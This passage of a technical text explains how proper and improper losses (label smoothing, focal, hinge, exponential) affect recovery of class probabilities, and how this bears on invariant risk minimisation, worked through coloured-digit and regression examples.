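Setting the derivative to zero gives e^(2s) = p/(1 − p), which confirms that the best score is half the log-odds, here 1.10. To recover p, we apply the link 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to the score from logistic loss and 1/(1 + e^(−2s)) to the score from exponential loss. Applying the logistic link to the score from exponential loss gives 0.75 instead of 0.9.

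Label smoothing changes the training labels. The usual target is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Label smoothing multiplies this vector by 1 − α and adds α/K to every entry. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, lists leading models for vision, speech recognition and machine translation that use it. As Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023) explain in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, the average target for class k at a given input is

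(1 − α)·pₖ + α/K.

Label smoothing replaces each one-hot label with a weighted average of that label and the uniform distribution, where the uniform distribution has weight α. Minimising cross-entropy on the smoothed labels returns the same weighted average of the conditional class probabilities and the uniform distribution. With two classes, α = 0.1 and a true probability p = 0.9, the result is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.86. Since we chose α, we can recover p as (0.86 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.9.

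Undoing the change can fail for a real network, which only approximates the minimiser. With α = 0.1, an output of 0.97 would convert to a probability of 1.02. Yamasaki and Tanaka therefore propose smoothing the model's output in the same way as the labels before computing the loss. The two operations cancel, so the modified loss returns p itself. Its weight at q, as defined in the previous section, is (1 − α)²/(s(1 − s)), where s = (1 − α)q + α/2. With α = 0.1, the weight at q = 0.01 is about 15, compared with 101 for cross-entropy, so errors near 0 and 1 matter less. As α approaches 1, the modified loss approaches squared error, up to scaling. The paper finds that the modified loss uses data less efficiently than cross-entropy when the model family contains the true probabilities, but is more robust when it does not. In an experiment with a neural network, the modified version performed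 better than ordinary label smoothing.

Errors in the labels can have the same effect as label smoothing. Suppose a labeller picks a class uniformly at random for a share α of the cases. The probability of recording class k is then (1 − α)·pₖ + α/K, as before, and a strictly proper loss returns these probabilities of the recorded labels. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that such training doesn't recover the probabilities of the clean labels, although under a simple model of label noise the classifier stays as accurate. Unlike with label smoothing, we usually don't know α, so we can't correct for it.

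### Focal loss

Focal loss, which researchers introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, is cross-entropy multiplied by a power of the probability that the model did not give to the true class. If the true class received probability v, the loss is −(1 − v)^γ·log v. The exponent γ is often 2, and γ = 0 gives cross-entropy. The extra factor reduces the influence of examples that the model already classifies confidently. With two classes and γ = 2, the expected loss is

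−p(1 − q)²·log q − (1 − p)q²·log(1 − q).

Write φ(v) = (1 − v)² − 2v(1 − v)·log v. Setting the derivative to zero gives

p·φ(q)/q = (1 − p)·φ(1 − q)/(1 − q).

At p = 0.9 the solution is q ≈ 0.694, where both sides are about 0.32. The expected loss is 0.088 at this q and 0.187 at the true probability. Raising q from 0.694 to 0.9 lowers the loss by only 0.03 for a patient with the disease, because the extra factor has already made that loss small, but raises it by 1.3 for a patient without the disease. One patient in ten doesn't have the disease, which is enough to make the higher q worse.

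Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, prove that focal loss is not strictly proper for any positive γ, but that its minimiser always gives the most likely class the highest probability. With two classes, the minimiser is underconfident unless the true probability is 0, one half or 1. With many classes, it can also be overconfident, as in the paper's example with 1,000 classes.

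They also show how to recover the class probabilities. Let h(v) = v/φ(v). Solving the condition above for p gives

p = h(q) / (h(q) + h(1 − q)).

At q = 0.694 the two values of h are 2.79 and 0.31, so the formula returns 0.90. With K classes, we divide each h(qₖ) by the sum of all of them, using the φ for the chosen γ. The correction needs no tuning and never changes which class has the highest probability. With two classes, it is a special case of the conversion formula that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker gave in 2002. The hinge loss has no such correction, because its minimiser is 1 for many different values of p.

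In a simulation with three classes and known probabilities, networks trained with focal loss gave the right class the highest probability but were underconfident, and the correction removed almost all of the error. On photographs, the correction helped a network that read house numbers, but after standard training it made a network's confidence less accurate on the CIFAR-10 image collection. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that large networks trained on limited data become overconfident, so they never reach the minimiser for which the formula was derived.

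Komisarenko and Kull (2024), in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, explain why focal loss can give good probabilities even without a correction. They prove that using focal loss is equivalent to making the model's output more confident with a fixed map and then applying a proper loss. If 80 of 100 training cases with the same input are positive, the best output under focal loss with γ = 2 is a little above 0.62, rather than 0.8. Networks tend to be more confident on new data than their accuracy justifies, and this underconfidence can offset that tendency. How well the two cancel depends on the network and the amount of data, whereas the correction formula is exact for the population minimiser.

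### Which distortions lose information?

The table shows the output that minimises each expected loss at two values of the true probability p. If the output is the same at both, p cannot be recovered from it.

| Loss | Best output at p = 0.6 | Best output at p = 0.9 | How to recover p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error or cross-entropy | 0.60 | 0.90 | Already p |
| 0-1 loss on a thresholded probability | Anything above 0.5 | Anything above 0.5 | Impossible |
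| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | Impossible |
| Hinge loss (raw score s) | 1 | 1 | Impossible |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.86 | (q − 0.05)/0.9 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.54 | 0.69 | h(q)/(h(q) + h(1 − q)) |
| Logistic loss (raw score s) | 0.41 | 2.20 | 1/(1 + e^(−s)) |
| Exponential loss (raw score s) | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1/(1 + e^(−2s)) |

We can therefore recover p exactly when different values of p always lead to different outputs. In the digit experiment, minimising 0-1 loss gave the same output for 0.8 and 0.9, so the output did not show the difference between the two environments.

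A reversible distortion can still be useless in practice. The power losses |y − q|ʳ show how one kind of distortion turns into the other. For r greater than 1, the best report satisfies

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(r − 1)).

At p = 0.9 the report is 0.675 for r = 4, 0.75 for r = 3, 0.9 for r = 2 and 0.988 for r = 1.5. As r approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, so the report approaches 1 for every p above one half. At r = 1 the loss is absolute error, and the report no longer determines p. Even at r = 1.1, the report for p = 0.9 is within a billionth of 1, so a small error in the network's output would make p impossible to recover.

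### Means and medians of numerical outcomes

When the outcome is a number instead of a class, squared error returns the mean and absolute error returns the median. Suppose the five equally likely lengths of a hospital stay are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 days. The mean is 4 days and the median is 2. The expected squared error is 16.4 for a forecast of 4 days and 20.4 for a forecast of 2 days. The expected absolute error is 3.2 for a forecast of 4 days and 2.4 for a forecast of 2 days.

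The expected squared error of a forecast x is (x − mean)² plus the variance, so only the mean minimises it. Under absolute error, a small increase in the forecast raises the loss for every outcome below it and lowers the loss by the same amount for every outcome above it. The expected loss therefore falls until half of the probability lies below the forecast, which is the median. This also explains the result for classes, since a label that is 1 with probability 0.9 has median 1.

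A loss elicits a feature of a distribution, such as the mean, if that feature alone minimises the expected loss. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that a loss mismatched to the forecast can favour a forecaster who knows less. In his simulation, three forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. A statistician knows how the prices arise and always reports the true mean, an optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist, but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. The median minimises expected absolute error, and here it is less than half the mean because prices are usually small and occasionally very large. A forecaster who knows as much as the statistician but reports the median has an absolute error of 0.86.

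No loss elicits the variance on its own. Suppose one did. An outcome certain to be 0 and an outcome certain to be 1 both have variance 0, so reporting 0 would minimise the expected loss in both cases. Reporting 0 would also minimise the expected loss for a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, because that expected loss is the average of the other two, but the coin toss has variance 1/4. Waghmare and Ziegel note that a loss can elicit the mean and the variance together.

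Minimising squared error on a number returns only its conditional mean, which contains much less information than the whole distribution. For example, a stay that always lasts 4 days and a stay that lasts 0 or 8 days with equal probability both give a prediction of 4 days. Class labels avoid this problem if we code them as one-hot vectors, because the mean of such a vector is the list of all class probabilities. If we instead labelled three classes 1, 2 and 3 and predicted that single number, the probabilities (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) would both give a prediction of 2.

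### Forecasts that change the outcome

So far, the true probability p has stayed fixed while the report q varied. This fails if people act on the report in a way that changes the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, study such forecasts, which they call performative. They define a forecast as correct if it matches the distribution of outcomes after it is published. A correct forecast may not exist. For example, suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections is above one half, and distancing always prevents them. Then a forecast above one half leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many.

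The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving separate outcome probabilities for each possible response, such as many infections without distancing and few with distancing. Both forecasts are correct whatever the government does. This works if the response separates the forecast from the outcome, which roughly means that the forecast can affect the outcome only through the response. The outcome probabilities given each response then don't depend on the forecast, so a correct forecast exists.

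Even then, however, a classically proper score can favour an incorrect forecast. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, an agent picks whichever of two actions has the higher forecast probability of success. Suppose the agent is a doctor, and patients recover with probability 0.5 under treatment A and 0.25 under treatment B. If the forecaster reports these probabilities, the doctor chooses A and the expected squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the doctor chooses B and the expected squared error falls to 0.1875, although half as many patients recover.

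With a fixed p, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), and the forecaster cannot change the second term. But here the forecast determines which treatment the doctor chooses, and so which p applies. The forecaster can therefore lower the expected error by steering the doctor towards the treatment whose outcome is easier to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if people may respond to forecasts in any way, this problem affects every classical score that meets a mild condition.

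They offer two remedies. The first applies if the response separates the forecast from the outcome and the agent always chooses the action that looks best according to the forecast. Paying the forecaster the benefit the agent actually obtains is then a proper score. In the example, the forecaster earns 1 for a recovery and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5 for the correct forecast and 0.25 for the false one. Any forecast that leads to treatment A earns the same, so this payment doesn't reward accuracy about the chosen action. Adding a strictly proper score for that action solves this, provided the score is too small to make a worse action profitable. If we add 0.2 times (1 − squared error), the correct forecast earns 0.65 on average and the false one about 0.41.

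The second remedy is to score the forecaster by an estimate of the regret, which leaves out the term p(1 − p). Estimating that term requires at least two observed outcomes for each action. The response doesn't have to separate the forecast from the outcome, as long as some forecast is correct for the actions people take. But the score tests the forecast only for those actions. In the example, the false forecast has no regret, because the doctor chooses B and 0.25 is the correct probability for B. The forecaster no longer gains by steering the doctor away from A, but still isn't penalised for it.

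## Why does a classifier that is optimal everywhere imply equal class probabilities only under such a loss?

A model that learns from the X-rays of several hospitals may use features that are associated with pneumonia only at those hospitals, such as the type of scanner, and then fail at a new one. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method, pools all the data and minimises the average loss, so it uses any feature that lowers that average. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed an alternative, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which keeps the data from each environment (here, each hospital) separate and looks for a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in all of them. In their example, 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. The best prediction from the background therefore differs between the two sets, but the best prediction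 from the shape of the animal could be the same. The loss determines whether a single classifier that uses the background can still be optimal in both sets.

### The IRM problem

Let Rₑ(h∘φ) be the population risk, in environment e, of the classifier h on top of the representation φ. IRM chooses φ and h to

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(h∘φ), subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on φ has a lower risk than h.

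A predictor h∘φ that satisfies the constraint is an invariant predictor. The constraint alone does not guarantee a useful φ. If each class has the same frequency in every environment, a φ that maps every input to the same value satisfies it, because the same prediction is then optimal everywhere. Minimising the summed risk excludes this φ whenever a more informative one also satisfies the constraint.

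The constraint is about the minimisers of a loss, but the aim is a stable relationship between φ and the label. Arjovsky and colleagues connect the two in a short remark. Because squared error and cross-entropy return conditional expectations, a common optimal classifier exists exactly when the expected label given φ(X) = r is the same in any two environments where the value r occurs. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, adds that for discrete labels the same holds for the full class probabilities. Wu and colleagues make this a definition. A representation is conditionally invariant if

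Pₑ(Y = k | φ(X) = r) = Pₑ′(Y = k | φ(X) = r)

for every class k, every two environments e and e′, and every r that occurs in both. This definition mentions neither a loss nor a classifier, which is why Wu and colleagues prefer it for their analysis.

Forré (2021), in *Transitional Conditional Independence*, points out that ordinary conditional independence applies only to random variables, so writing the same condition as "the label is independent of the environment given φ(X)" would require giving every environment a probability. If a researcher picks three hospitals without drawing them at random, giving them probabilities would make the statement about a mixture of the hospitals instead of each one. Forré's definition requires one conditional distribution of the label given the representation that is correct in every environment. IRM also requires one function for all environments, but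 that function only has to minimise a loss.

### The proof, and where it uses each assumption

The vector pₑ(r) contains the class probabilities given φ(X) = r in environment e. As before, minimizing the risk in each environment splits into a separate problem for each value r.

Suppose first that φ is conditionally invariant. For each r, set h(r) = pₑ(r), where e is any environment in which r occurs. The choice of e doesn't matter because the class probabilities agree across environments. In every environment, h then gives the true class probabilities at each value that occurs there. If the loss is proper, no other prediction has a lower expected loss, so h minimises the risk in every environment. Wu and colleagues state this result as a proposition.

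Suppose h minimises the risk in both e and e′, and let r be any value that occurs in both. Because h may be any function, h(r) must minimise the expected loss at r in each environment. Otherwise we could lower the risk by changing h at r alone. If the loss is strictly proper, the only minimiser in e is pₑ(r), so h(r) = pₑ(r). The same argument in e′ gives h(r) = pₑ′(r). Therefore pₑ(r) = pₑ′(r), and φ is conditionally invariant.

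Under these assumptions, IRM reduces to choosing the conditionally invariant representation with the lowest summed Bayes risk. The classifier must then output the shared class probabilities.

Only the second half of the proof needs strict propriety. If the class probabilities agree, a common minimiser exists even under 0-1 loss, but under that loss one can also exist when the probabilities differ.

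Both halves of the argument assume that h may be any function. If h could output only 0.25 or 0.75, the best output under squared error for a green image in the digit experiment would be 0.75 whether the true probability was 0.9 or 0.8. The environments would then share a minimiser without having equal class probabilities. Restricting h can also rule out a common minimiser when the relationship is the same in both environments. Suppose that a numerical label always equals r², that r is uniform between 0 and 1 in one environment and between 0 and 2 in the other, and that h must be a straight line. The best line then has slope 1 in the first environment and slope 2 in the second.

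This is why Wu and colleagues need a family of classifiers large enough to contain the conditional probabilities. If the environments cover different values of φ, the family must also contain the function that joins their conditional probabilities. IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, is far from meeting this assumption because its classifier only multiplies the output of φ by a number.

A minimiser also has to exist. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, note that none exists for logistic loss on raw scores if some value of φ determines the label, because the best score there is infinite. They fix the definition by requiring that, for every positive ε, some classifier comes within ε of the lowest risk in all environments at once. Cross-entropy on probabilities doesn't have this problem, since a model can output a probability of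 1.

### A common minimiser shares only what the loss returns

For any loss, let M(p) be the set of reports that minimise the expected loss when the true class probabilities are p. If h is unrestricted, a single h can be optimal in every environment exactly when, at each value r, some report belongs to M(pₑ(r)) for every environment e in which r occurs. For a strictly proper loss, M(p) contains only p, so the class probabilities must be equal across those environments. For other losses, only the quantity that the loss elicits must agree.

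The table applies this rule to a representation that records only the colour of an image. For a green image, the probability of label 1 is 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in the other.

| Loss | Best output at 0.9 | Best output at 0.8 | Common minimiser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error or cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.80 | No |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.77 | No |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.69 | 0.63 | No |
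| Exponential loss (raw score) | 1.10 | 0.69 | No |
| 0-1 loss | Anything above 0.5 | Anything above 0.5 | Yes |
| Absolute error | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Hinge loss (raw score) | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Under label smoothing, focal loss and exponential loss, the optimal output differs from the class probability p, but p can be recovered from it, so equal outputs still imply equal class probabilities. Kamath and colleagues use this argument for logistic loss, whose optimal score is the log-odds.

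The argument holds only if the distortion is the same in every environment. Suppose that labellers pick a class at random for 10% of cases at one hospital and for 20% at another. If the true probability of pneumonia at some value of φ is 0.9 at both hospitals, the probability of a recorded "pneumonia" is 0.86 at the first and 0.82 at the second. No single prediction at this value of φ then minimises a strictly proper loss at both hospitals, although the relationship between φ and the disease is the same at both.

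Under the loss |y − q|^1.1, the class probability can be recovered from the best output only in theory, because the best outputs for class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 differ by about one part in a million. Using colour formally violates the IRM constraint, but the difference is too small for any trained network to reveal.

### Coloured digits under 0-1 loss

Colored MNIST, the handwritten-digit experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues, shows what IRM selects when the loss returns only the likelier class. The label matches the digit (high or low) in 75% of images. The colour matches the label in 90% of images in training environment A, 80% in training environment B, and only 10% in the test environment.

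The colour is independent of the digit given the label, so the digit and the colour each multiply the odds of label 1 by their own factor. If high and low digits are equally common, so are labels 0 and 1, and the odds start at 1. A high digit multiplies them by 3 and a low digit divides them by 3. Green multiplies them by 9 in environment A and by 4 in environment B, and divides them by 9 in the test environment. Red does the reverse. For example, a low green digit in environment B has odds of 4/3, or a probability of 4/7.

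| Image | P(label 1), environment A | P(label 1), environment B | P(label 1), test |
|---|---|---|---|
| High digit, green | 27/28 | 12/13 | 1/4 |
| Low digit, green | 3/4 | 4/7 | 1/28 |
| High digit, red | 1/4 | 3/7 | 27/28 |
| Low digit, red | 1/28 | 1/13 | 3/4 |

In both training environments, label 1 is more likely for every green image and label 0 for every red one, whatever the digit. Let φ record both digit and colour, and let h predict 1 for green and 0 for red. Under 0-1 loss, h is optimal in both environments, so it satisfies the IRM constraint. Its error rates are 10% and 20%, and no classifier on any representation can do better, because the image contains no information about the label beyond the digit and the colour. This predictor therefore solves the IRM problem, although the class probabilities given φ differ between the environments in all four rows.

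Wu and colleagues prove that every solution under 0-1 loss predicts by colour. A solution must reach the lowest error in both environments, so it must predict the more likely label for each of the four kinds of image, and the two labels are never equally likely. ERM with 0-1 loss finds the same predictor, so the IRM constraint changes nothing. In the test environment the predictor is wrong 90% of the time.

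With a strictly proper loss, the representation that records both digit and colour violates the constraint, since 27/28 is not 12/13. Colour alone violates it too, while the digit alone satisfies it. Kamath and colleagues checked every way of grouping the four kinds of image and found three conditionally invariant representations:

- the digit;
- a constant;
- whether the digit and the colour point to the same label.

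Under the last two, the probability of label 1 is always one half, so they are useless for prediction. IRM with a strictly proper loss therefore selects the digit, and assigns label 1 a probability of 0.75 for a high digit and 0.25 for a low one. Kamath and colleagues also prove that adding training environments would not change this, because any two environments with different colour rates have the same invariant predictors as all possible colour rates together.

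The constraint lowers accuracy in training but raises it in the test environment. With labels coded 0 and 1, the figures of Kamath and colleagues imply that ERM with squared error has an expected loss of 0.49 in the test environment. Always predicting one half would give 0.25, and the digit predictor gives 0.19, the same as in training.

Arjovsky and colleagues also trained neural networks on the images, using IRMv1. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. IRMv1 reached 70.8% and 66.9%, and a network given only grey images reached 73.5% and 73.0%. The best possible invariant predictor has 75% accuracy in every environment. The IRMv1 result is somewhat optimistic because, as Kamath and colleagues point out, the training settings were chosen partly on the basis of test accuracy.

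### Hinge loss and other cut-offs

The counterexample of Wu and colleagues uses 0-1 loss, but it also works for hinge loss. The score that minimises hinge loss is 1 or −1, depending on which class is more likely, and in both training environments the colour determines the more likely class for all four kinds of image. At these scores the hinge risk is twice the error rate, so the risk summed over the two environments is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 for predicting by colour and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 for predicting by digit. IRM with hinge loss therefore selects colour. The same happens under absolute error, and under any loss whose minimiser depends only on which class is more likely.

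These losses can still expose some changes. If the colour matched the label in only 10% of the images of one training environment, green would favour label 0 there. No classifier based only on colour would then be optimal in both environments, even under 0-1 loss. A shift in class probabilities changes the optimal classifier under 0-1 loss only if a probability crosses one half.

A cost-sensitive 0-1 loss moves this threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the best decision for a green image is 1 when the probability is 0.9 and 0 when it is 0.8, so colour would violate the constraint. A digit-like feature whose probability moved from 0.7 to 0.6 would satisfy it, because the best decision is 0 in both environments. A strictly proper loss puts some weight on thresholds in every interval, including the interval between any two different class probabilities, so no single prediction is optimal for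 both. A proper loss with no weight between 0.8 and 0.9 has a common minimiser for colour, because every prediction in that interval is optimal in both environments.

### Comparing means or whole distributions

For numerical outcomes, squared error returns only the mean, so IRM with squared error compares means. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂ of the outcome Y:

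- X₁ is Gaussian noise with variance σ²;
- Y is X₁ plus independent Gaussian noise with variance σ²;
- X₂ is Y plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1.

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table gives the best least-squares prediction of Y from each set of variables and the variance of the residual (Y minus its prediction).

| Variables | Best prediction, σ² = 10 | Best prediction, σ² = 20 | Residual variances |
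|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 and 40 |
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952·X₂ | 0.976·X₂ | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091·X₁ + 0.909·X₂ | 0.048·X₁ + 0.952·X₂ | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only X₁ and the empty set give the same prediction in both environments. Since X₁ has the lower risk, IRM selects it and predicts Y = X₁. ERM on the pooled data gives X₂ a weight of 15/16, because X₂ predicts much better in training. If someone sets X₂ to a million, Y does not change, but the ERM prediction is wrong by more than 900,000.

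Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, uses a stricter criterion. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) states its assumption that, for some subset of the variables, the whole conditional distribution of Y given that subset is the same in every environment. In a linear model, this means the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals. The method tests every subset for this property and returns the variables common to all the subsets it doesn't reject. If the direct causes of Y have the property and the tests are valid at the 5% level, the method returns only direct causes with probability at least 95%.

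With enough data, invariant causal prediction rejects every subset in the example, because the residual variance doubles for the empty set and for X₁, and the coefficients change for the other two. It therefore returns no variables, although X₁ causes Y and the best prediction from X₁ never changes. This does not violate its guarantee, since an empty set contains no false causes. Bühlmann lists changing residuals among the ways the assumption can fail, and suggests testing only the coefficients in such cases.

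Which criterion is better depends on what the predictions are for. Arjovsky and colleagues allow the noise in Y to vary because noise levels vary in real problems and this variation does not affect the best prediction of the mean. But a hospital might plan its beds by the length of stay that 90% of patients do not exceed. In the example, this 90th percentile is X₁ + 4.1 in one environment and X₁ + 5.7 in the other, so a loss that elicits it has no common minimiser on X₁. A strictly proper loss for whole distributions has none either. Absolute error does, because the median is X₁ in both environments.

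For class labels the two criteria coincide, as long as the loss returns the class probabilities, because these are the whole distribution.

Invariant causal prediction also differs from IRM in that it takes the intersection of the surviving subsets, so it can miss a cause. Forré gives an example in which the environment affects X₂, X₂ affects X₁, and X₁ affects Y. The distribution of Y is invariant given X₁ alone and given X₂ alone, but the two subsets share no variable, so their intersection is empty. IRM would select the invariant representation with the lowest risk.

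Invariant causal prediction is cautious, which helps when false discoveries would do serious harm. Bühlmann describes an application to 6,170 yeast genes in which the method found only eight significant effects of one gene on another, and gene deletion experiments confirmed six of them. The method is less suited to images. Arjovsky argues that a fixed subset of pixels can't have a stable relationship with the label, because an object may appear anywhere in the picture. A learned representation can detect the object wherever it appears.

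### Values that occur in only one environment

Conditional invariance compares class probabilities only at values of φ that occur in more than one environment. If a value occurs in only one environment, the classifier's output there affects the risk only in that environment, so no other environment constrains which output is optimal, whatever the loss.

A representation that records the environment therefore satisfies the condition vacuously. Suppose every X-ray has the name of its hospital in one corner, and φ retains the whole image. Then no value of φ occurs at two hospitals. The classifier can output 0.9 for images from one type of scanner at one hospital and 0.8 for images from the same type at another, and still be optimal at both. Since φ retains everything, it also has the lowest possible summed risk, so it solves the IRM problem. The result is a separate classifier for each hospital,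 which gives no guidance on how to classify X-rays from a new one.

The idealised digit experiment avoids this problem because all four combinations of digit and colour occur in every environment. Large neural networks may not avoid it, since they can memorise which environment each training image came from. Kamath and colleagues describe an example by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski in which the environments barely overlap and a predictor nearly minimises the IRMv1 objective but does no better than ERM in distant environments. They also cite Ahuja and others, who argue that IRM can improve on ERM only if the environments overlap substantially.

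Overlap between the training environments is still not enough. Wu and colleagues construct a case in which the input reveals whether it comes from the target environment, where the model will run. Let φ* be a representation on which a linear classifier f*, with outputs 1 and −1, makes no errors in any environment. The flawed representation φ appends to φ* a bit that is 0 for every training input and 1 for every target input. The flawed classifier adds twice this bit to the output of f* and predicts the class from the sign.

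During training the bit is always 0, so the classifier makes no errors and φ is conditionally invariant. The distribution of φ can also be the same in all training environments. In the target environment φ is 1 or 3, so the classifier always predicts the positive class. If the classes are equally common there, its error is 1/2, the same as random guessing. Conditional invariance still holds if we include the target environment, because no value of φ occurs both there and in training.

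One could require φ to have the same distribution in every environment, which would guarantee overlap. But if the requirement covers only the training environments, it doesn't exclude the extra bit. It can also exclude the right φ. In the regression example, X₁ is the only useful invariant variable, but it would fail the requirement because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

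Wu and colleagues also give an example in which the target inputs also occur in training. Each input has two coordinates. In both training environments, the coordinates almost always have the same sign, and a positive sign means label 1. In the target environment, the signs almost always differ, and the label follows the first coordinate. Each coordinate alone is conditionally invariant across the training environments, with the same small error. In the target environment, the first coordinate has a tiny error rate ε and the second has 1 − ε. No loss can distinguish the coordinates in training, because both have the same distribution and the same class probabilities there.

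## How does a strictly proper loss measure a failure of invariance?

The IRM constraint is either satisfied or violated, so it doesn't distinguish a slight violation by colour from a severe one. Training by gradient descent also needs a quantity that can shrink gradually. One such quantity is the increase in risk when all environments share one classifier on φ instead of each having its own.

### The cost of sharing a classifier

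Give each environment e a positive weight πₑ, such as its share of the training data, with the weights summing to one. For a fixed representation φ, define

gap(φ) = min over h of Σₑ πₑ Rₑ(h∘φ) − Σₑ πₑ (min over h of Rₑ(h∘φ)).

The first term is the lowest pooled risk of a single classifier, and the second is the average of the lowest risks in the separate environments. The gap between them is never negative, because every environment could use the shared classifier. If the gap is zero, the best shared classifier is also the best in every environment. So for any loss with a minimiser, the gap is zero exactly when φ satisfies the IRM constraint.

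For a proper loss, the gap has an explicit formula. Let πₑ(r) be the probability that a case with φ(X) = r comes from environment e. The pooled class probabilities at r are p̄(r) = Σₑ πₑ(r) pₑ(r). The expected loss L(p, q) of a report q when the truth is p is linear in p, so the average expected loss of a shared report q at r is

Σₑ πₑ(r) L(pₑ(r), q) = L(p̄(r), q).

The best shared report is therefore p̄(r), while the best report for environment e alone is pₑ(r). The cost of sharing in environment e is the regret of reporting p̄(r) when the truth is pₑ(r), and this regret is a Bregman divergence. Averaging over environments and inputs gives

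gap(φ) = E[ D(pₑ(r), p̄(r)) ],

where D is the Bregman divergence of the convex function G that defines the loss.

The tangent terms cancel in the average because the differences pₑ(r) − p̄(r) average to zero. This leaves the average of G(pₑ(r)) minus G(p̄(r)).

If the loss is strictly proper, D is zero only when its two arguments are equal. The gap is then zero exactly when pₑ(r) = p̄(r) for every environment in which r occurs, which is conditional invariance. A value of r that occurs in only one environment adds nothing to the gap, so a representation that includes the hospital's name has a gap of zero.

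### Mutual information and variance

Under cross-entropy, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the gap equals

H(Y | φ(X)) − H(Y | φ(X), E) = I(Y; E | φ(X)),

where H is entropy and E is the environment. This is the conditional mutual information between label and environment: how much learning the environment reduces uncertainty about the label, for someone who already knows φ(X). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, writes the IRM constraint for cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers as the statement that Y is independent of E given φ(X), which holds exactly when this quantity is zero. Federici, Tomioka and Forré, in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, use the case φ(x) = x to measure concept shift, the part of a distribution shift that remains after accounting for changes in the inputs.

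Under squared error with two classes, D is (pₑ(r) − p̄(r))², so the gap is the variance of the class probability across environments, averaged over r. With K classes, the gap is the sum of the K variances. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) applies the same idea to whole conditional distributions. It represents each environment's distribution of the outcome as a linear operator and sums the squared distances of these operators from their average. The sum is zero exactly when the conditional distributions agree.

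Mutual information treats the environment as a random variable, which Forré rejects when an experimenter chose the environments. As long as every weight is positive, the choice of weights affects the size of the gap but not which representations have a gap of zero. For two environments with weights w and 1 − w in which r is equally common, the squared-error gap at r is w(1 − w) times the squared difference in class probability. If one of two hospitals supplies 90% of the data, the gap is about a third of what it would be with equal shares.

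Wu and colleagues use a measure that needs no weights. They replace the best classifier for one environment with the best classifier for another, and show that the increase in log risk is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of class probabilities. For colour in the digit experiment, the increase is 0.037 nats in the environment with 90% agreement and 0.044 nats in the one with 80%. Both are about four times the gap, because the pooled probability lies halfway between the probabilities in the two environments.

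### The gap for coloured digits

Weight the two training environments equally. For a green image, the class probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8, and the pooled probability is 0.85. The lowest risks for colour alone are:

| Loss | One shared classifier | Separate classifiers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.4227 | (0.3251 + 0.5004)/2 = 0.4127 | 0.0100 |
| Squared error | 0.1275 | (0.09 + 0.16)/2 = 0.1250 | 0.0025 |
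| 0-1 loss | 0.15 | (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15 | 0 |

For the digit alone, the gap is zero under all three losses.

The gap for colour is small even under cross-entropy, because a prediction of 0.85 is nearly right in both environments. By definition, the pooled risk equals the average separate risk plus the gap, so ERM already penalises the gap with a weight of one. On this data, that weight is far too small to make ERM prefer the digit. If we minimise the pooled log risk plus λ times the gap, the total is 0.423 + 0.010λ for colour and 0.562 for the digit, so the digit has the lower total only when λ exceeds about 14.

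Even that is not enough if the method can choose any representation. An image can have one of four combinations of digit and colour, and a representation can merge some of them. The table shows the main alternatives to the digit as a representation.

| What φ records | Log risk | Gap | Squared-error risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and colour | 0.354 | 0.0085 | 0.109 | 0.0029 |
| Both point to label 1, both point to label 0, or they disagree | 0.370 | 0.0028 | 0.117 | 0.0003 |
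| Colour | 0.423 | 0.0100 | 0.128 | 0.0025 |
| Digit | 0.562 | 0 | 0.188 | 0 |

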